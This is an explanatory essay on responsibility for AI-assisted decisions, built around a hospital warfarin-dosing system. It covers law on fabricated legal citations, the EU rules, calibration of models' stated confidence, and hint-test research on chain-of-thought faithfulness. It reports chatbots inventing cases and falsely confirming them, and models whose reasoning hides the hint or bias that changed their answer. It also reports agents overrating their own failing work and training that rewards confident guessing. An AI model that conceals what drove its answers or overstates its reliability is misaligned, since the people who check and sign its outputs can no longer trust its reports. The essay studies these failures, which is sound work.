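The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that AI will cause some harms for which nobody is to blame, but they deny that this is new. Bridges occasionally collapse even when everyone took proper care, and we still build them. They would accept such harms from AI if the technology reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person low and fails as rarely as engineers can manage. On this view, an explanation matters if it helps make failures rarer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that people have yet to settle what proper care means for AI, and that engineers shouldn't settle it alone.

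Peter Königs argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022) that it is much less clear than the sceptics assume exactly when a gap arises. If installing the dosing system was reckless, for example, the people who installed it are to blame for the harm, although they could not tell which patients it would reach. If installing it was reasonable because ordinary dosing is worse, a bleed is the kind of misfortune that medicine has always had. Perhaps the best candidate for a real gap is a serious harm that results from many small mistakes by different people, none bad enough to deserve much blame, but that happens without AI too.

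Königs also asks why a responsibility gap would matter. One worry is that people may take less care if nobody is to blame, and that victims may go without compensation. Another is Sparrow's claim that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. Königs thinks neither worry justifies the alarm. The law can deal with much of the first worry by making suppliers pay, whether or not they deserve blame. If he is right, we needn't demand an explanation just to ensure that somebody is to blame, though an explanation may still show that someone should have foreseen an error.

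A patient's family may want someone to talk to them about what happened, as well as compensation. Maximilian Kiener, in *Can we Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), assumes that responsibility gaps exist and asks whether a person can close one by choosing to. We can make an act permissible by consenting to it, and he argues that we can make ourselves answerable in a similar way, by declaring that we are. He rejects the stronger proposal that a commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. That seems right, because volunteering doesn't make an innocent person guilty, although she can take on a duty to answer before or after the harm.

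On Kiener's view, the pharmacist's signature could be useful even if she didn't understand the system, because it could give the daughter someone who has committed to answering her. The pharmacist can make that commitment without an explanation from the system, but she may need one to keep it. If all she can say is that the system proposed 3 mg, she is answerable for the dose but can't explain it. The commitment must also be voluntary, and it may not be if she would lose her job for refusing to sign.

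Others hold that a person can be responsible because of their role, whatever they chose or understood. Beckers mentions a captain, responsible for everything that happens on the ship, and a parent, responsible for a child's behaviour. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by assigning responsibility for autonomous weapons through the military chain of command. A hospital could similarly make the chief pharmacist responsible for the choice of system and the ward pharmacist responsible for noticing what a competent pharmacist would notice.

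An explanation can change what these roles require, but not who holds them. If the system reports that a kidney result is missing and the pharmacist signs anyway, she has neglected her job more seriously than if it had reported nothing.

Profit is another possible basis for responsibility. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that the companies that design these systems profit from them and often have the most assets, so they are in the best position to compensate people who are harmed. This argument holds whether or not the system explains itself, but it only gives a reason for the companies to pay and doesn't show that they did anything wrong.

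### How an explanation can move the blame

Lima and colleagues worry mainly that explanations could make it harder to hold developers responsible. We blame people partly for the reasons they acted on, and a system whose output includes reasons can look as if it acted on them. People may then blame the system, which cannot compensate anyone, and overlook the company that built it.

People may also be blamed for decisions a system makes about them. If a bank tells a rejected applicant what income would have got her the loan, the refusal can seem to have been within her control, even if she has no way to earn more. Lima and colleagues say less about professionals who use AI systems, but they suggest that responsibility may shift from designers to these users because the users are closer to the harm.

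Lima and colleagues predict that explanations would make people blame AI systems more for harm, but they don't test this in an experiment. The studies they cite found that people blame AI systems even when the systems don't explain themselves.

It seems plausible that explanations would shift some blame to the pharmacist. Suppose the system proposes 5 mg and displays "no interacting drugs", although the antibiotic is on the chart. If it had displayed no reason, people might ask why the hospital bought such a system, but they are now more likely to ask why she didn't compare the message with the chart. A stated reason can improve her chance of catching an error, and if it does, it is fair that she has less excuse for missing one. But if the system's reasons sound equally convincing when the dose is wrong, she loses part of her excuse without being better able to catch errors.

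### How the law assigns responsibility

Courts have to decide who pays or faces a penalty even if nobody understands the system. In June 2025, the High Court in London considered two matters in which lawyers had cited cases that did not exist. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, a barrister had cited five such cases in a claim about housing for a homeless man. In the other matter, a claim for about £89 million, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI tools.

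The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, much as they would if a trainee had done the work. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that others could face proceedings for contempt of court.

The following month, a federal judge in Alabama imposed harsher penalties in *Johnson v. Dunn*. A lawyer had used ChatGPT to add what turned out to be false citations to two motions. The judge publicly reprimanded him and two colleagues whose names were on the motions but who had not checked them. She removed all three from the case and referred them to the state bar.

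Lawyers can catch the cases a chatbot invents by looking up each one, without knowing how the chatbot works or predicting when it will invent a case. Asking the chatbot is no substitute. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case it had supplied was real, and it wrongly replied that it was. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

The pharmacist cannot check a dose so easily, because no database lists the right dose for each patient. She can fairly be expected to look for the antibiotic on the chart, but not to foresee an unusual reaction that nothing on the chart suggests.

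In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for a wrong answer from its chatbot that no employee had approved. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after his grandmother's death, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page on the airline's website said that he could not. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It reached this decision without evidence about how the chatbot worked.

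The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on organisations before anything goes wrong. Under Article 14, suppliers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, stay alert to overreliance, and interpret the outputs. The overseers must also be able to reject or reverse an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months.

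Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already cover, which would probably include a dosing system. Neither article makes the person overseeing a system liable for its errors.

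Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer must pay if its defective product injures someone, even if it was not at fault. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. The injured person normally has to prove the defect and show that it caused the injury, but opacity can count against the manufacturer. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the court must presume what she cannot prove, provided she shows that it is likely. The court must also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as the directive requires.

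Under the EU's product liability directive, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective. The maker of Matthias's elevator therefore could not escape liability just by pointing out that the elevator had changed its own settings. But the stranded executive would get no compensation for missing a meeting, because the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data.

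A dosing system is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so a wrong dose alone doesn't prove a defect. A court might compare the system's error rate with that of pharmacists and consider what the supplier had told the hospital. A manufacturer can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although national law may remove this defence. Where the defence is available, part of Matthias's gap remains, and the patient may bear the cost.

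### What a signer needs

None of these rules settles whether the pharmacist deserves any blame. Blaming her for signing is fair only if she could have done something useful before she signed. To do that, she would have needed time, evidence and the authority to refuse.

The AI Act doesn't say how much time the person who signs must have for each decision. Suppose the system gets 1 dose in 100 wrong, and she catches 90% of the errors when she has 12 minutes for each dose but only 50% when she has 4. If the hospital raises her workload from 40 doses a day to 120, the number of wrong doses she signs in a year rises from about 10 to about 150, though she works just as hard. The hospital is responsible for the increase because it set the workload.

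She also needs evidence that could change her mind, including the original chart and not just the system's summary. And she needs real authority to refuse. If she has to write a report every time she rejects a dose but can approve one with a click, or if her manager counts rejections against her, she will be under pressure to sign.

Refusing one dose doesn't protect the next patient, so somebody must also be able to act on the pharmacist's concerns and suspend the system. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, warns that hospitals and suppliers don't always make clear who is responsible for choosing, validating, monitoring and correcting clinical AI. If nobody is responsible for correcting the system, she may report the same fault every week and still have to sign for the next dose.

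The hospital may also be unable to explain what happened. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, argue that the organisation that must explain an AI-assisted decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Several companies may control different parts of the process, and firms often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the retrieved documents, or the settings and later processing that shaped the result. After an update, it may be impossible to tell which configuration produced a decision. This is the judgement of two practitioners, not a survey finding, but the sub-postmasters in the Horizon scandal had a similar problem.

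Time limits can make the problem worse. The Product Liability Directive generally gives an injured person three years to sue, starting when she knows, or should know, about the injury, the defect and who is liable. Suppose a patient bleeds in March and sues the supplier the following January. If the hospital kept its logs for only the AI Act's six-month minimum, and no other law required more, it could have deleted them in September. The file might then show only the dose and the pharmacist's signature.

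## How well an AI's stated confidence matches how often it is right

The pharmacist could use a confidence percentage beside each dose to decide which doses to check most carefully. But the same system produces both the dose and the percentage, so she needs some reason to believe the percentage.

### Why a system cannot vouch for itself

Suppose a hospital tests an AI dosing system by asking it, after each dose, whether the dose is right. The system answers yes 10,000 times, and the hospital records 10,000 successes. A system that was wrong half the time could have produced the same record. The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* also made the mistake of relying on a system to check its own answers when he asked ChatGPT whether a case it had given him was real.

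The philosopher William Alston discussed the problem in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). An argument that a source is reliable is epistemically circular if we have to rely on that source to accept the premises. In *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000), Jonathan Vogel gives the example of a driver who has never checked whether her fuel gauge is accurate. She sees that it reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Vogel uses the case against process reliabilism, the theory that Durán adapted to computers. Under that theory, each of her steps seems to count as justified if the gauge is reliable, even though she has learned nothing about the gauge.

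Alston thought that some circularity was unavoidable, because we cannot check our senses without using them. The pharmacist's problem is easier because she already trusts the laboratory's INR and the experts who decide the right dose in test cases, and neither depends on the dosing system. If the system has marked 1,000 doses "95% sure" and the experts find that about 950 were right, she has a reason independent of the system to believe the next "95% sure".

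Agreement between a system's own outputs can't replace those outcomes. In their position paper *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose training language models to be consistent with themselves, which can include making a model's descriptions of its behaviour match what it does. They note that developers can often do this without an outside source of truth, but that developers would normally combine it with training on correct answers to rule out trivial solutions. For example, a system that proposed 3 mg for everyone, and accurately predicted that it would, would be perfectly consistent but often wrong.

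### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with the share of its outputs that prove right, so that it is right on 70% of the answers it marks 70%. To measure this, researchers usually sort answers into bins, such as all those with a confidence between 90% and 100%. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

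expected calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|.

The Brier score is instead calculated from each answer separately. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose three systems each answer the same 1,000 questions and get 800 right. The first gives a confidence of 95% for every answer, and the second gives 80%. The third gives 98% for 750 answers, of which 735 are right, and 26% for the other 250, of which 65 are right.

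| Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% every time | 0.15 | 0.1825 | 0.50 |
| 80% every time | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 98% on 750 answers, 26% on 250 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.92 |

The second and third systems are both perfectly calibrated, but a signer can use only the third's stated confidence to decide which answers to check. If she checks the 250 answers the third system marked 26%, she will examine 185 of the 200 wrong ones. If she checks 250 of the second system's answers, she has to choose them at random and will examine about 50 wrong ones. The third system has better discrimination, which is how well stated confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones. AUC measures discrimination as the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half.

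Poor calibration is easier to fix than a confidence score that never changes. Once the hospital knows that the first system is right 80% of the time when it states 95% confidence, it can correct the number without changing the system. If a system gives every dose the same score, correcting that score still won't show which doses are wrong.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the system states c, its expected score is

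p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on what the system states, and the first is smallest when c equals p, so the system gets its best expected score by stating its actual chance of being right. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. The plain distance between c and y isn't one, because a system with an 80% chance of being right would get its best expected score by claiming 100%.

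### Ways of obtaining a confidence figure

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a percentage, which works with any chatbot. The percentage depends partly on how the request is worded. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same trivia questions. They then asked for the models' confidence in the same answers in several equivalent ways, such as how likely the answer was to be wrong. For between 4% and 9% of answers, the wording alone moved the stated confidence across an 80% threshold. If the pharmacist checked only doses with a stated confidence below 80%, rewording the prompt would change which doses she checked.

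Anyone with access to a model's token probabilities can use those instead of its stated confidence. They are most useful when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. In a longer answer, the probability also depends on wording, since "3 mg" and "three milligrams" split the probability of the same answer. Even for a single letter, there is more than one way to calculate the probability. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared the raw probability of the chosen letter with its share of the probability given to all the valid letters. Researchers report both under the same name, but switching from one to the other changed the expected calibration error by 0.149 on average.

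A third method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. This detects random errors but not mistakes the model makes consistently. When Meyer and colleagues collected three extra answers to each question, all three repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. Agreement predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Claude, compared with 0.96 and 0.94 for the confidence each model stated with its answer. These figures are rough because the models made so few errors.

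Much higher figures for repeated answers can be misleading. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.999 for ten repeated answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small model. That figure relies on counting how many of the ten answers were correct, but a pharmacist without an answer key could count only how many agreed with each other.

Researchers can also train a second program to predict success from a model's internal activity. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) report that this predicted success better than methods based on the generated text for three small models doing programming and database tasks. A hospital that rents a commercial model usually cannot see the model's internal activity, so it would need the supplier to do this. The remaining option is to train the model itself to state percentages that better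 match how often it is right.

### Why training can reward confident guessing

Many developers train models on questions with known answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then gets an average reward of 0.2, while "I don't know" gets 0. Any confidence the model states doesn't affect the reward, so a wrong answer gets 0 whether the model said it was 99% or 20% sure. People who rate answers may make this worse if they prefer answers that sound confident.

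A scoring rule can change this incentive. One method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, gives each answer

y − (c − y)².

A guess with a 20% chance of being correct now scores 0.04 on average if the model states 20% confidence, but about −0.52 if it states 95%. More generally, a model that states its true chance p of being correct scores p² on average, so it can still raise its score by finding better answers.

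Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download and that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They trained it on mathematics, then measured it on eight sets of mathematics questions and eight sets on other subjects. Calibration error is in percentage points:

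| Training | Calibration error, mathematics | Calibration error, other subjects | AUC, mathematics | AUC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 34 | 47 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 32 | 52 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Reward that includes the Brier score | 14 | 31 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Examples of varied confidence, then the same reward | 9 | 18 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The scoring rule worked less well than it might have because models learn only from the confidence percentages they give, and low ones were too rare to be rewarded often. Before training, Qwen3-8B and two similar models gave a confidence below 50% for fewer than one in twenty answers, even though many answers were wrong.

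Wang and colleagues therefore first showed the model examples with a wide range of confidence percentages. They collected 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence by averaging the model's success rate on the question with 100% if the answer was right or 0% if it was wrong. If the model got a question right 40% of the time, the target was 70% for a right answer and 20% for a wrong one. The model learned the low percentages from wrong answers without learning to imitate the reasoning in them.

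Cacioli's attempt to train Gemma 3 4B failed at first for a similar reason. The registered plan used only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the training examples stated high confidence, and the AUC fell from 0.55 to 0.51. When Cacioli put the other questions back, the AUC rose to 0.77. The model then almost always stated either 5% or 95%, but 22% of the answers marked 5% were right, as were 77% of those marked 95%. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but was badly calibrated, which relabelling the two values could largely fix. However, the second attempt was exploratory, and the training also cut the share of right answers from 57% to 50%.

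The column for other subjects matters most to a hospital. Even after the best training in the table, stated confidence on those subjects was off by 18 points on average. If a supplier calibrated a system on published exam questions, the pharmacist would have little reason to trust its percentages on her wards.

### Results for frontier models

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The test had 50 questions each on physical puzzles, calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. For each question, the model chose one of four options and stated a probability. Each model took the test three times. A volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one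 minute per question.

Someone who guessed every answer and said 25% would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. That comparison is hard to interpret, because the models got far more than a quarter of the questions right. It is also useful to ask what a model would have scored by stating its overall accuracy every time. If its accuracy is a, that score is a(1 − a), which appears in the last column:

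| Who answered | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 77% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The best models' confidence percentages clearly helped indicate which of their answers were right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's percentages were no better overall than a constant 69%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's were much worse than a constant percentage. The volunteer got fewer questions right than the best models but gained the most from varying the stated confidence between answers.

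Larger models within a family generally did better, but a newer model was not always better calibrated than an older one. Flash-Lite came last although it was among Google's most recent models in the test. The errors included both overconfidence and underconfidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, which would take up a signer's time but protect patients better than overconfidence would.

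These results are encouraging but narrow. Identifying the fifth word of a chapter is unlike making a decision about warfarin, and Anthropic and Google have both announced newer models since. Meyer and colleagues found similarly good results with Claude Sonnet 5, whose stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 5 points on average, but they tested it on only 99 trivia questions.

Their study also shows that measuring overconfidence depends heavily on scoring the answers correctly. Automatic marking had counted four of DeepSeek's right answers and three of Claude's as wrong, for example because the model wrote a name in a different form. When a confident right answer is marked wrong, the model looks overconfident. If a hospital scored a model against an expert's answers, the expert's mistake about the right dose would have the same effect.

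### Results for small open models

Hospitals that want to keep patient records on their own computers may prefer a small model that they can download. The evidence suggests that small models' stated confidence is much less reliable than that of frontier models, whose sizes are mostly secret but probably far larger. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models on 524 trivia questions. Each had 3 to 9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that are adjusted during training. The models stated a confidence of 95% or more on 91.7% of their answers on average, although they got only 59% to 76% right. Two of them never stated a confidence below 50%. AUCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance.

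Cacioli also asked the models to state their confidence by choosing from ten phrases, ranging from "no chance" to "almost certain". This prompt disrupted their answers, and five of the seven models fell below 5% accuracy. The percentage test used only one simple prompt, so a better prompt might improve the results. The models did tend to state lower confidence on questions that most of the models got wrong, which suggests that they had some useful information that their stated percentages mostly didn't reflect.

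The overconfidence was worst on difficult questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee gave five small models questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with ten options each. The models got 16% to 29% right, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence their token probabilities implied. On easier tests, the stated figures were often no worse than the token probabilities. A hospital that checked calibration only on routine cases could therefore get a reassuring result that doesn't hold for difficult ones.

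One of the five models, Mistral-7B, gave a readable confidence figure for fewer than 1% of its answers in two of the tests when researchers used one wording of the original question. If researchers leave out the answers that lack a figure, they may report good calibration for a system that usually gives the signer no percentage.

### Agents that judge their own work

An AI agent does a task in many steps, such as reading files, changing code and running it. Its confidence has to cover the whole sequence, and one early mistake can spoil everything after it.

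Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three frontier models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems. A separate copy of the same model then inspected the finished code and estimated the chance that it was correct. Automated tests decided whether it was:

| Model | Average estimate after review | Tasks that passed | AUC after review | AUC before the attempt |
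|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The models were slightly better at telling successes from failures when they saw only the task, before any attempt. The differences are too small to be reliable with 100 tasks, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code may reassure a reviewer who would otherwise have considered how hard the problem was.

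Some of the code counted as failing may have been correct. OpenAI judged in July 2026 that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken. But even if the tests had wrongly rejected good code on 30 of the 100 tasks, the true success rates would have been at most 65%, 52% and 57%, all below the estimates.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, the ordinary reviewer was 85% sure that a one-line change was correct. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would discard the change's result, and was only 25% sure. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the new instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad code by about the same amount. The hospital could get that effect by relabelling the estimates, which would not make it any better at choosing which work to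 check.

Estimates made during the work weren't much better. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell nearly as much on tasks Claude failed as on those it completed. A second opinion from another company's model also offered little protection. When the three models predicted success or failure before the attempt, they agreed on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

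Experience of failure helps some models but not others. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most contracts at first but only about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and made almost nothing. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimated chances of success, so their losses came mainly from overestimating those chances. Even after seeing their own failures, all the models predicted success more than half the time.

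Training with a scoring rule can also improve an agent's confidence estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model to state, at each step, its chance of finishing the task. In a simulated household, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. In a separate experiment on recorded attempts, training raised the AUC, a measure of how well the estimates separate successes from failures, to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three settings. But a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output did better than the trained model in two of the three, so the model's apparent self-knowledge may partly reflect how long the work has taken.

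The trained model was better at recognising tasks it would fail than at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. If that holds for larger systems, an agent's confidence will be more useful for deciding what to delegate than for deciding whether to sign the finished work.

### Conformal prediction

Instead of trusting a percentage, the hospital can have the system list several possible doses and choose the length of the list so that it contains the right dose at a known rate. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, does this for any system that gives each possible answer a score. For the fixed-purpose classifier it works as follows:

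1. The hospital collects 999 past cases whose right doses experts have settled and which the supplier did not use in training.
2. For each case, it takes the probability that the classifier gave to the right dose and subtracts it from 1. The result is a strangeness score, which is high when the right dose looked unlikely to the classifier.
3. The hospital decides how often the list may miss the right dose, say 10% of the time. It sorts the 999 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 900th as its limit. Suppose the limit is 0.85.
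4. For a new patient, the system lists every dose whose strangeness score is 0.85 or less, which means every dose with a probability of at least 15%.

If the classifier gives 93% to 3 mg and little to anything else, the list contains only 3 mg. If it gives 30% to 2 mg, 41% to 3 mg, 20% to 4 mg and 9% to 5 mg, the list contains 2, 3 and 4 mg.

The guarantee holds if the new patient is like the past ones, in the sense that all 1,000 cases were equally likely to have come in any order. The strangeness score of her right dose is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. In 900 of those places, the score is no higher than the limit, so the list includes the right dose. The chance of this is therefore 90%, or slightly more if some scores are equal.

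The guarantee holds even if the classifier's probabilities are inaccurate. If the classifier is overconfident, the limit adjusts to compensate. If it cannot distinguish good doses from bad ones, the lists become too long to be useful. Applying the method to a language model that writes free text is harder, because someone must first decide which answers could go on the list and how to score them.

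The 90% is an average over patients. Suppose that 100 of the next 1,000 patients have kidney failure. The list could include the right dose for 855 of the other 900 patients (95%) but for only 45 of the 100 with kidney failure, the group most in need of care. It would still be right for 900 of the 1,000 patients, or 90%. A program could also meet the 90% standard by listing every possible dose for nine in ten patients, chosen at random, and no doses for the rest.

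The hospital can set a separate limit for patients with kidney failure if it has enough past cases of that kind. But each patient also has a particular age, diet and set of medicines, and each added detail leaves fewer similar past cases. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved in 2021 that, without further assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee useful lists for every combination of details. The guarantee also lapses if the supplier updates the classifier or the ward starts admitting a different kind of patient.

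The guarantee can also fail because of how the pharmacist uses the lists. She might reasonably decide to sign whenever a list contains a single dose and study the chart only when it contains several. Suppose 600 of 1,000 lists contain a single dose, which is right for 510 patients, and the other 400 include the right dose for 390. Then 90% of all the lists include the right dose, but 15% of the doses she signs without studying the chart are wrong. Before she adopts that rule, the hospital has to measure how often the single-dose lists are right.

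## Whether an AI's account of its own reasoning is true

The pharmacist can't learn from a confidence figure, even an accurate one, why the system proposed a dose. If the system is a language model, she can ask it for a reason, and it may generate the explanation that it proposed cutting the warfarin from 5 mg to 3 mg because the patient has started an antibiotic. She can check whether the antibiotic would justify a lower dose, but not whether it influenced the proposal.

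### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it sounds convincing, and faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. If a system explains a reduced dose by citing an antibiotic, but really cut the dose because the request came from the surgical ward, its explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation would cite the ward, which would not convince a pharmacist.

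Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that language models' explanations of their own outputs are highly plausible, but doubt that they faithfully describe how the models produced those outputs. Developers train models to write coherent, helpful text, so convincing explanations are to be expected. In the researchers' view, a model has no access to information about how it calculated its answer, and asking for an explanation can change the answer. Plausibility also depends on the reader, since a doctor may see the flaw in a technical-sounding diagnosis that convinces a patient.

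Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out four requirements that a model's written reasoning must meet to count as a faithful explanation:

- Causal relevance. The stated steps matter to the answer. If someone can change "healthy kidneys" to "failing kidneys" in the reasoning and still get 3 mg, the step about kidneys was irrelevant.
- Causal dependence. The answer comes from the stated steps and not from something else. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to add up the sides of a triangle, 5, 12 and 13, and someone slips into the question a line that gives the total as 32. The model may copy 32 without mentioning that line.
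- Completeness. The reasoning leaves out nothing decisive. It need not describe every calculation in the network.
- Soundness. The steps meet the proper standards for the subject, such as logic or law.

Soundness fits badly with the other three requirements. Barez and colleagues call all four necessary, but they also say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly and its text can describe that reasoning accurately. A statement that the system cut the dose because of the ward would describe unsound reasoning, but it would be very useful to the pharmacist. Soundness bears on whether the dose is justified, which she has to judge anyway.

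People who build AI systems often don't address whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, a central claim depended on the written reasoning being a true account of what the model did. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

### The hint test

Researchers usually don't know the true cause of a model's answer, so they have no direct way to tell whether an explanation names it. The hint test gets around this by planting a cause:

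1. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again with an added hint that points to a wrong answer, say D. The hint might be a sentence stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. They keep the cases in which the answer changes from B to D. Only the hint was different, so it probably caused the change.
4. They check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

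In an early experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the answer in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on one set of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the position and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

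In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to write long chains of thought before answering. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 25% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in about 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have found an argument for D but no sign that the hint had led the model to drop B.

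Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, most of them newer than those two. The models answered 498 questions with six kinds of hint, and in 10,276 cases they switched to the hinted answer. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, as judged by another language model. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not do consistently better. It also varied with the hint:

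| What the hint said | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% |

The two hints that the models acknowledged least often resemble inputs a dosing system would receive every day: the dose it last proposed and a consultant's opinion in the notes.

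The scores depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that the new judge accepted a wider range of statements as acknowledgement. On the same outputs, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% with one method of judging and 98.9% with another. If a supplier claims that its system's explanations are 95% faithful, the hospital needs to ask which hints the supplier planted and who judged the results.

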